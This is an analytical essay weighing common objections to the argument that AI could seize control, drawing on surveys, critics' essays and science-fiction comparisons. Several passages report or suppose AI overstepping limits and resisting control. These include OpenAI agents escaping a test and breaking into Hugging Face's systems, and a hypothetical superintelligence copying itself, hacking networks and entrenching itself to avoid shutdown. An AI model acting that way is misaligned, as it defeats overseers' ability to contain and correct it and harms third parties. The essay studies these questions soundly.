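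The best evidence so far is about whether people think machines can feel. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median researcher gave 1%. For 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%. The public gave a higher chance that it would never happen, with a median of 25% against the researchers' 10%.

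Most people think that today's machines feel nothing, but few are certain of it. Consistent with this, *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming found a majority of Americans willing to grant language models some possibility of consciousness. That majority would include anyone who put the chance at only 5%.

Two other results from Dreksler and colleagues are more relevant to the objection. A majority of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. No task on the list drew that answer from a majority of the researchers. 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, while 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Each person saw only half of the statements in that part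 of the survey, so the public's figure is based on roughly 400 people.

The public seems to connect feeling with both ability and danger more closely than the people who build AI do. This may help explain the appeal of the second premise, although people can believe that feelings would make a machine more dangerous without believing that a machine without them is harmless. Someone who is relaxed about AI only because they think it has no feelings could start to worry after a few long conversations with a chatbot that talks convincingly about its inner life, even though the danger would be the same as before.

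### Switching it off

Many people who grant that a machine could have dangerous aims still expect to be able to turn it off. One person in the 2023 study, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, didn't see why nobody could just shut down the computer it was running on. Eric Schmidt, who was then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, said much the same in 2016. He asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.)

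Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In their reconstruction, a superintelligence, meaning a machine that greatly outperforms people in virtually every kind of thinking, could threaten humanity only after passing a series of checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy completely, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. People have an opportunity to step in at every checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

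This is appealing because the chance of failing at every checkpoint can look very small. If people have an even chance of stopping the machine at each of five independent checkpoints, the chance that they fail at all five is about 3%. But the checkpoints are probably not independent, because a single mistake could defeat all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people never realise the machine is dangerous, and they can't stop a danger they haven't recognised. Then the chance of failing at every checkpoint is at least 20%, however many there are. (These numbers are only illustrations.) Schmidt's two questions are also dependent, since the second matters only if the answer to the first is yes.

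Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once the machine exists. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, break into computer networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do enormous damage. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, as Russell also said.

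This reply relies heavily on a definition. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning, persuasion and everything else, then of course it wins every contest one can describe. But ability isn't the same as power. A perfect chess player with only a king left will lose to a competent amateur who has a king and a queen. A brilliant machine on an isolated computer, with few ways to act and people checking each of them, might be in a similar position. The doubter can add that weaker machines will come first, and that their clumsy attempts will put people on guard. Still, the doubter can't assume that anyone will keep the machine in a bad position, because people build these systems to use them, and a system that can't reach anything isn't much use. The claim that we could switch a machine off is therefore more convincing as advice to preserve that ability than as a prediction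 that somebody will use it.

The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would rely on people for energy, chips and buildings, much as people rely on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it would probably find ways to get what it needed without human help. Even if it couldn't, the argument works only against extinction. An AI could still take control and keep people working, just as farmers control the cows they depend on and take good care of.

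The earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine, is the most promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful, tamperproof computer was "don't build one". People who campaign against superintelligence agree entirely, so the advice is not an objection to their position. It works only if people recognise the dangerous machine before they finish it and everyone able to build it refrains. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either condition will be met. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and the tools for looking inside the models can give plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. The heads of several of those companies have since asked for a slowdown themselves, which weakens this last piece of evidence, though asking for a slowdown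 is much easier than carrying one out.

### Whether the danger is human

"AI isn't dangerous, people are" does not depend on any switch. Swoboda and colleagues name it the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it along these lines. AI can threaten human existence only through some human failing, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice. So reducing those failings would reduce the threat. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. (They treat the distraction claim as a separate argument, since it concerns attention and not machines.)

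The main objection is to the last step. Society can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at once, and it may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter. Another objection is to the opening premise, since scattered researchers might each behave sensibly and together produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a human failing too, a failure to coordinate. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the premise is true of all technology and tells us nothing specific about AI. The remaining worry is that some of these failings may be incurable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and no one knows how to fix that through more effort.

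Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of "the danger is human," which may mean that somebody will build AI carelessly or that somebody will use it to hurt people. If an engineer's mistake brings down a bridge, the fault is human, but the bridge has still collapsed. The control argument is largely about mistakes of this kind, since nobody chose the goals in step 2, so blaming the builders is not an objection to it. Blaming malicious users is a competing prediction about where the harm will come from, and it calls for different precautions. Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists would not stop a machine from going wrong in the hands of careful, well-meaning people.

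It is reasonable to put misuse first, but it doesn't follow that misuse is the only danger. Misuse needs no superintelligence, and researchers have already shown how easily some of it could happen. In one demonstration that Swoboda and colleagues cite, an AI system built to design medicines instead designed thousands of potential chemical weapons.

In a 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 12% gave no opinion. The 52% do not necessarily think AI is only a tool, because the question asked which danger was greater, and someone who was terrified of both had to choose one. But nobody who firmly believed that machines can't act for themselves would have chosen autonomous agents, so at least a third of the country apparently does not see AI as only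 a tool.

In CBS News's September poll, most Americans worried both that people would misuse AI and that AI would act on its own to harm people. If most people have the second worry, those who are sure it can't happen must be a minority, although "act on its own" could also describe a malfunction. Pew's open-ended answers from the year before don't clearly conflict with Quinnipiac's results. More people mentioned control (17%) than crime and ill use (11%), but Pew counted false information separately, at 18%, and much of that is also misuse.

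### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that neither company knew at first. Chughtai cited the break-in when he left Google DeepMind, and it is the obvious example to raise with anyone who says a machine only does what it is told.

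The incident is good evidence against the strict form of that claim. OpenAI had set up a controlled test, but the agents did not stay inside it, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they felt anything. The incident also counts against Schmidt's old confidence that people would notice, because for a while they didn't.

The argument that the danger comes from people still fits the incident quite well, because people built the agents, gave them a task and ran a test that failed to contain them. Sceptics can also point out that software has run out of control before without having aims. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet far faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, and nobody concluded that it was seeking power. The comparison is good up to a point, but Morris's program followed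 a fixed procedure that he had written, including the mistake in it. Agents are more like the chess program in that they work out their own steps towards a result, and they can affect much more than a chess game.

The better reply is that the agents carried out an assigned task in an unacceptable way, which is not the same as having an aim of their own. Defenders of the control argument will say that step 3 describes exactly this, since the machine in Russell's example was only trying to fetch coffee. They are right, but a break-in during a test is far from permanently disempowering humanity, and the incident does little to close the gap between Thorstad's first claim and his third. It should greatly change the view of someone who was certain that machines can't do such things, but have less effect on someone who already expected badly supervised software to cause trouble.

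The break-in's effect on public opinion is unknown. Quinnipiac and CBS both polled people after it became news, and neither published earlier results for the same question. Sceptics would find it harder to explain an agent that kept its access after finishing its task, or that resisted when people tried to revoke that access.

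## Comparison with science fiction and failed prophecies

Many people reject the control argument without identifying a step they think is wrong, because it reminds them of *The Terminator* or of a preacher who named the day the world would end. They are taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by the record of similar claims rather than by the details of its argument. Everyone does this. For example, most people who get an email from a stranger offering a share of a fortune rightly delete it without reading the attached documents.

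Few members of the public give science fiction as their reason. Only about ten people did so in the Rethink Priorities survey. Published critics seem to make the comparison more often. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and his colleagues, opens by calling extinction by AI a well-known Hollywood plotline. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* the day after several Anthropic employees said online that AI could kill billions of people. His first point, that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build a superintelligence, denies step 1 and does not depend on the comparison with fairy tales.

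### "That's science fiction"

Films in which machines take over the world are made up, but it doesn't follow that machines will not do so. Writers also made up journeys to the Moon long before anyone went there. Resemblance to a film counts against a claim only if false claims resemble films more often than true ones do. Film-makers choose plots that hold an audience. If that has no connection with what will happen, the resemblance is not evidence either way.

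The LessWrong post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) gives a reason why the ideas people know from films might be worse, on average, than the other ideas they have heard of. Most bad ideas disappear before anyone hears of them, but a bad idea that makes a good film can become famous.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 ideas about the future, 100 right and 900 wrong, and that films have used one in ten of each. People eventually hear of all the right ideas, but they hear of a wrong one only if it was in a film. Of the 190 ideas they then know, the 90 that never appeared in a film are all right, while only 10 of the 100 from films are. Anyone who noticed this would learn, with good reason, to distrust film plots.

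But one in ten is also the share of right ideas among the original 1,000, so appearing in a film leaves an idea as likely to be right as it was before. Being well known usually counts in an idea's favor, but not when the fame comes from films. The fame of the robot uprising is therefore no reason to believe in it, but it doesn't weaken any other support for the control argument.

A better version of the objection is that fiction may explain why people find the scenario plausible. Most of them have watched machines rebel in films since childhood, and people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily picture it. If films produced the belief, people would hold it whether or not it was true. Fiction could have influenced the experts too. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out humanity, appeared in 1920, forty years before Norbert Wiener's warning.

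If this objection is right, polls that find widespread fear of AI partly reflect Hollywood's influence, and nobody should cite them as evidence that the danger is real. But the objection would not show that any of the four steps of the argument is false. It also depends on the claim that films make people afraid of AI, which researchers have tested.

### What films do to opinion

Most people have seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% had seen none of several such films. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

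Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, have studied stories about AI, partly in a joint project that produced the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. Two of them, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sort the English-speaking world's stories into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, they pair the hope of dominance through smarter weapons with the fear of an uprising. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about all eight. The survey described the uprising as AI enabling "computers to become more powerful than us". Of those surveyed, 44% had heard of this idea from the media or in conversation. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely.

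The idea that AI could seek control was already familiar years before ChatGPT, and many people believed it. But when Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. A quarter mentioned robots, perhaps partly because of films.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans in 2020 what came to mind when they thought of AI, and 11% mentioned science fiction (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Those who did were neither more nor less supportive of AI than the others after the researchers controlled for differences such as education and politics. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as something that could get out of hand.

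When Brewer and his colleagues later questioned 1,205 of the same people again, watching science fiction predicted changes in their support for AI only in combination with other habits, and the direction varied. Among people who followed technology news closely, science fiction fans became more favourable to AI than people who hardly watched any. Among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family became less favourable than those who rarely did. These combinations are weak evidence, because together they explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support.

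Surveys like these can't separate the effects of films from differences between people who watch them and people who don't, but an experiment can. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one on autonomous weapons and reported it in Good Authority. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and critics of the campaign accuse them of borrowing from films to frighten the public. Carpenter and Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used that name. The name made no difference to how many people opposed the weapons. They also asked which science fiction films people had seen, putting this question before the weapons questions for half the sample and after them for the other half. Being reminded of the films first had no significant effect overall, but it increased opposition among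 the most devoted fans, who were already more opposed than other people.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the weapons' name did not affect support for a ban. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil reported an experiment in which some Americans saw menacing AIs from films, some saw household robots or virtual assistants, and some saw no picture. The pictures did not change their opinions about AI, but what they read did. Support for AI was higher among people who read about social progress than among those who read about a Pandora's box. The researchers also found that support was lowest when the Pandora's box text came with a menacing picture, so a film image may strengthen an argument someone is already making.

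These experiments count against the idea that a mention of the Terminator frightens people into opposing AI. They provide much less evidence about the better version of the objection, which concerns a lifetime of exposure, because they tested only a reminder. If everyone already knows the image, one more picture will change very little. Measuring the full effect would require people who had never come across these stories, and they would be hard to find.

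In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) found that even people who avoid science fiction know its plots. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

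The figure of 50 out of 60 is far higher than Brewer's 11%, probably because the interviews were long and the students had to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots. They easily described uprisings and machine dictatorships. When they tried to imagine a very good future, most of them described little more than smart homes and robots that wash the dishes.

The students could picture an AI uprising, but this did not lead them to expect one. Most thought science fiction contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The students tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and come to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI,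 which made the films seem exaggerated to some and more realistic to others.

Films therefore seem to make a takeover easy to imagine, but also give people a reason not to take it seriously. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that real concerns may lose credibility because they sound like film plots, but their interviews weren't designed to measure this. A researcher could measure it by giving two groups the same four-step argument and adding a remark about *The Terminator* for one of them.

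Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, is an example of the first effect. "People relate to that," he said of the film in the report carried by Boston 25 News, citing it as a reason for concern. The film gave him a way to talk about losing control, but his greatest concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate at all hours.

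The films also misrepresent the argument in ways that make it easier to reject. Skynet, the system in *The Terminator*, becomes conscious and turns on humanity, and a viewer who finds this silly may dismiss the control argument for the same reason. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer to the actual argument, because it kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. To check whether an objection applies to the argument or only to the films, a listener can set aside the robots, the guns and the hatred and see whether the objection still holds.

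### "The end of the world is always being predicted"

People who compare the argument with failed prophecies have a record to point to, which makes theirs the stronger of the two comparisons. They reason like this:

1. Many people have predicted the end of the world.
2. All of them were wrong.
3. The control argument is another prediction of the same kind.
4. So it is probably wrong too.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a post written to help activists answer this objection, concedes that the argument is legitimate but weak. We can estimate its strength with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a historian has collected 200 false predictions of the end of the world and no true ones. Then *s* is 0 and *n* is 200, so the next prediction has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true,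 or about 0.5%.

The rule comes from assuming at the outset that every success rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the success rate is *p*, the probability of 200 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Weighting each rate by that probability puts almost all the weight on rates close to zero, and the weighted average is exactly 1/202.

A chance of 1 in 202 is about a tenth of Carlsmith's first estimate of 5%. It is low enough to justify scepticism towards a stranger who announces the end of the world, but not low enough to justify ignoring him completely, since few people would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. The historian would need about a million failed predictions for the same rule to give a chance of one in a million.

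The answer also depends heavily on which predictions belong in the class. The numbers in the first two rows of this table are made up, and the third row uses a list from *Memetic Judo #1*.

| What counts as one prediction | Number that failed | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Every recorded announcement of the end | 200 | 1 in 202 (0.5%) |
| Every separate idea, with revised dates counted once | 20 | 1 in 22 (4.5%) |
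| Every warning backed by many scientists | 4 | 1 in 6 (17%) |

Merging the repeated predictions is reasonable, because a preacher who moves the date ten times has not given ten independent pieces of evidence. That change alone brings the estimate close to Carlsmith's. The last row is not a reason for alarm, because with so few cases the rule mostly reflects its starting assumption. For a kind of prediction nobody had made before, it would give 1 in 2.

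Will Petillo, who contributed the list of scientific warnings to *Memetic Judo #1*, thinks such warnings are the right comparison for warnings about AI, because most prophecies of doom were religious and few had expert support. He lists four: a population that outgrows its food supply, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. By his count the record is fairly good, since the first warning was false but the other three described real dangers that people averted, or partly averted, by acting on the warnings.

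His count is generous, and he admits he made the list from memory. For example, few scientists expected the ozone hole to end humanity. The larger problem is that a disaster people prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen, so both sides can claim many of these cases. The list also leaves out a clear false alarm. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They found that it wouldn't by doing the calculations, rather than by citing earlier failed predictions of the end of the world.

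Most defenders of the control argument also differ from prophets in giving probabilities. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If the true figure is 10%, people have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so their survival would hardly count against him, and it would be unfair to call his forecast a failure in 2036. But a forecast that almost no outcome could disprove is also hard to give credit for, and sceptics can reasonably ask for predictions that could turn out wrong sooner.

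### The missing successes

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction predictions would therefore contain no successes, even if such predictions were fairly reliable. For this reason, one commenter on the *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* post calls humanity's record of survival essentially worthless as evidence.

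That goes too far. Imagine a large number of planets, each with 200 predictions of extinction. On half of the planets the predictions are always false, and on the other half each has a 1% chance of coming true. All of the first half survive, but only about 13% of the second half do, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Of the planets that still have historians, 88% are therefore in the safe half. Survival is some evidence of safety, even though every surviving historian has the same unbroken list of failures. (Some philosophers would object that people can't treat their own survival as a surprise, since they could never have observed anything else. The dispute is not settled.)

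The problem doesn't arise for disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation or an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless. The fact that people outlived earlier prophecies also reveals little about a new kind of danger, since no machines existed in earlier centuries that could have taken control.

Both sides can also extrapolate from other historical trends. The same post observes that the total value of what people consume has been rising for 12,000 years, which suggests that the future will be full of things people like. Its author admits that the curve fitted to this growth makes no predictions for 2047 or later. *Memetic Judo #1* answers with horses and mules, whose numbers in the United States fell sharply once engines could do their work. It also borrows an argument from Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, that the damage one accident or attack can do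 has grown as weapons advanced from the sword to gunpowder to the nuclear arsenal, and will eventually cover the whole Earth.

Commenters on the first post call this "reference class tennis". One points out that every other human species has died out. The post's author replies that, even with that record, people might still expect to last for thousands or millions of years, so it gives no reason to worry about AI in particular. He is right, and none of these trends should settle the matter, because each side chose its trend after deciding what it believed.

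### Cegłowski's talk

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, combined the comparisons with fiction and religion in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), still circulates ten years later. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it in June, a day after thoughtpeddler posted it on the forum Hacker News (*Superintelligence*, 2026), where readers argued about it at length.

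Cegłowski judges the fear of AI from both the inside and the outside view, and he explains the difference with a story. Visitors in strange robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and after an hour of talk their case seems unanswerable. Someone taking the inside view would have to believe them, while someone taking the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they belonged to a cult.

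On the inside view, he responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, breaking it into six premises. Several of his objections target the last premise, that an AI would want to redesign itself repeatedly and so would quickly become far more intelligent than people. For example, he says nobody can become a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery. The four-step argument doesn't depend on this premise, because people could build very capable machines gradually by ordinary engineering.

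Cegłowski's best-known objection is that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a carrier. Like the example of the chess player left with only a king, this is meant to show that intelligence is not power. But Hawking could have asked somebody to pick up the cat, and people generally decide where cats live. Cegłowski also cites the emus that defeated Australian soldiers armed with machine guns in the 1930s, but emus have never been serious rivals for control of Australia.

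He also had a roommate who was the smartest person he ever met but did little except play *World of Warcraft*. This is a fair objection to step 3, since great intelligence need not come with great ambition. It is less reassuring about AI systems, because companies train them to finish tasks and would have trouble selling one that didn't.

Another of his objections supports the other side. He mocks the proposed solution by saying that people can't even make a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming a machine with values that stay fixed while it rewrites itself. But anyone who agrees should find step 2, about goals that nobody chose, more believable.

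Cegłowski says that people who accept the argument look, from the outside, like followers of a religion. In his description, they expect a being with the powers of God, promise themselves immortality, insist that everyone must act now, and ask for money. Nine years later, Eryk Salvaggio's *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) compared going to a conference on the subject to attending a church service for someone else's faith.

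The comparison with prophecy describes some people well, but appeals for flood relief are also urgent and ask for money. Some people hope AI will bring immortality, but that hope is not part of the argument that AI could seek control. One reader in the Hacker News discussion wrote that he had only ever heard sceptics talk about God, and that the believers he knew of expected something more like a chess computer that could also think about other things.

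The outside view also has to change when the people who hold the belief change. In 2016 Cegłowski could describe them as a Silicon Valley subculture with some famous admirers. By 2026 hundreds of AI researchers had signed the statement on extinction, and most Americans told pollsters they were worried. The worry could still be wrong, and many of these people may have got it from one another, but they don't much resemble the robed cult members in Cegłowski's comparison.

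Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about but impossible to test with current technology. The criticism was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because researchers can test parts of the argument on a small scale, as they did with the agent that kept collecting keys. The Hugging Face break-in was an unplanned test of another part.

Cegłowski ends with less certainty than his jokes suggest. He says people today understand the mind about as well as the alchemists understood matter, and are terribly mistaken about things they can't yet identify. But alchemy is an awkward example for a sceptic, because physicists eventually learned how to turn other metals into gold, as the alchemists had hoped to do. Cegłowski himself says the same knowledge led to a metal that can destroy a city. Somebody who dismissed transmutation in 1700 because of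 the people who believed in it would have judged the alchemists correctly but wrongly concluded that it was impossible.

### When a ridiculous conclusion counts as evidence

Cegłowski distrusts people who "reach preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" and feel sure of them. The serious argument for this distrust is that a ridiculous conclusion is itself evidence of a hidden mistake. For example, a well-known algebra trick seems to prove that 1 equals 2, but one line divides by zero. A student who can't find that mistake should still be certain that there is one.

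The strength of this reasoning depends on how unlikely the conclusion was to begin with and how often persuasive arguments turn out to be wrong. Suppose a listener gives AI takeover a 1 in 1,000 chance before hearing the case for it. Suppose also that clever people could make a persuasive case nine times out of ten if the conclusion were true, and one time in ten if it were false. A persuasive case then multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance only to about 0.9%. The listener can find no fault with the argument and still reasonably think its conclusion is almost certainly false. A listener who started at 1 in 10 would end up at 50% after hearing the same case.

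Calling an AI takeover ridiculous means assigning it a very low probability before considering the argument, and that requires a reason. There is an excellent reason to do this with a supposed proof that 1 = 2, because the conclusion contradicts arithmetic. An AI takeover contradicts no known fact, only the expectation that life will go on much as before. That expectation is usually a good guide but has been wrong about some very large changes.

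Ernest Rutherford's remark that atomic power was "moonshine" is a popular warning against this kind of confidence, but he wasn't just going by how the idea sounded. According to UnHerd, he had to fire so many protons to hit a single lithium nucleus that he would always put in more energy than he got out. He was right about that method, but atomic power came from a different one, the chain reaction. The example is therefore better evidence that careful objections can miss something than that people should ignore their sense of the absurd.

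In the comments on his post about the ridiculousness argument, the author tries applying it to himself. He says the chance of catastrophe would be about 99% if Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of AI were right, but he lowers it to about 60% because theories often fail in unexpected ways. He thinks there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and a 40% chance that Yudkowsky is wrong but catastrophe comes for some other reason. A sceptic would ask what supports the 40%, since a conclusion normally loses much of its support when the argument for it fails.

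Other commenters reply that impressions like these are useful for deciding which arguments to examine, but that what people find when they examine an argument should mostly replace their first impression. This is good advice for people who can tell a sound argument from a clever one, but Cegłowski doubts that he can. He used to listen to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night and arrive terrified. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that each crackpot history he read convinced him completely until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Alexander concluded that he should stop trusting his sense of being convinced.

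People who know this about themselves are right to be wary of the control argument, but they have as much reason to be wary of Cegłowski's talk, which is funny, well written and full of examples that are hard to answer on the spot.

Someone who has heard only the conclusion can reasonably start with a low probability, perhaps 1% or less, because of the long record of failed prophecies, though not because of the films. That record doesn't justify a probability of zero, and when everyone's life is at stake, even a 1% chance is reason enough to spend a few hours reading the four steps and a critic such as Thorstad. A reader who then finds step 3 unconvincing has a much better reason for doubt than the argument's resemblance to a film or a cult.

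People who can't judge the steps of the argument can learn most from how well each side's smaller, earlier predictions hold up. Defenders of the argument expect capable systems to resist correction or take resources they were not given, and to do so more often as they improve. Sceptics expect such behaviour to stay rare, or to disappear as engineering improves. Either side could turn out to be wrong about this within a few years, and finding out would not require a catastrophe.

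## The claim that the warnings are hype

Many of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone also earn their living from AI, and a common response is that their warnings are hype. Critics who say this may be making any of at least four claims. One is that AI is less capable than its makers say. Another is that the makers talk of doom because it makes their products sound powerful. A third is that they do it to get regulation that suits them. A fourth is that the talk distracts people from harm that AI already does, whatever the speakers intend.

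People often make several of these claims at once. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) writes that there is no evidence for the predictions, that they are self-promotion, and that people may conclude they hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the claim about capability denies a step of the control argument.

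| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable than advertised | Systems fail at the advertised work when outsiders try them | Outsiders confirm what the companies announced |
| Companies warn of doom to make their products look powerful | Warnings appear when companies need money and stop when they cost money | Companies keep warning when it loses them customers or delays products |
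| Companies warn in order to win favourable regulation | They back only rules that hurt rivals more than themselves | They back rules that cost them most |
| Talk of doom distracts from present harms | Concern and action on present harms fall as talk of doom rises | Both rise together, or present harms get as much attention as before |

### Whether AI is less capable than advertised

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast mocking AI hype and wrote the book *The AI Con*, are among the firmest proponents of the first claim. In an interview with the Californian broadcaster KQED, they argued that the term "AI" is misleading and that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin, since both assume that the technology is enormously powerful or soon will be. In 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated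 claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Skeptics argue that AI companies profit when people believe in their products, that technology companies have often promised things that never arrived, and that AI's results so far fall far short of the promises. They conclude that nobody should expect machines that outperform people at everything. Jones lists some failed predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years and Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse.

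Sceptics often add cryptocurrency to the list. It also attracted huge investments and promoters who said that anyone who stayed out would be left behind, and some of the same people moved on to AI. But most of a coin's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, so belief in the technology was a large part of what promoters were selling. A programmer can check within hours whether an AI system has fixed a faulty program. The comparison works better for AI companies' share prices. The LPE Project, a group of legal scholars, complains that politicians who criticise AI's effects are "critics, not skeptics" and so are missing a speculative bubble. They may be right about the bubble, but a technology can work even when its investors lose money, as railways did after British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s.

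In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and that only a few chosen companies could use the model. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* calls the evidence unsettling but compares the announcement with one from 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and then released it without any disaster. The comparison is fair as far as the publicity goes, but Anthropic's claim differs in that the companies that make the operating systems can check whether the flaws exist.

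The other event was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The tech critic Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents impress investors. Perhaps they do, but this break-in had a victim, so it is hard to explain as salesmanship alone.

Cal Newport's essays show how the capability claim has shifted. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written soon after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, he said the best coding models struggled to produce anything much beyond basic demonstrations. A year later, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he described agents that millions of developers use every day, and compared the most dangerous kind to horses with Gatling guns loose in Times Square.

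He still doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the danger lies in a narrow type of agent that has hacking tools, few safety checks and days to work unsupervised, and that companies could stop making it at almost no cost. As evidence that ordinary coding agents are safe, he cites OpenAI's report that it checked tens of millions of records of their work and found no serious incidents. (Here the sceptic is the one taking a company's word.)

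Sceptics have grounds for reading company reports closely. Quanta Magazine (2026) looks at a famous story from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's account left out the testers' prompts and interventions, so the model seems much more independent than it was.

None of these results establishes step 1, because a system that can break into computers may still be far from outperforming people at nearly everything. Newport says that someone who gave a talk on fencing in a cloned Tyrannosaurus would first have to explain why cloning one is possible. A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence, but doubts that language models will lead to it, replied in the comments. If thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, he wrote, and the sceptics among them expected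 it to take 15 years rather than five, people should certainly be discussing fences. Another reader answered that such expert forecasts have a poor record, citing self-driving cars and fusion power.

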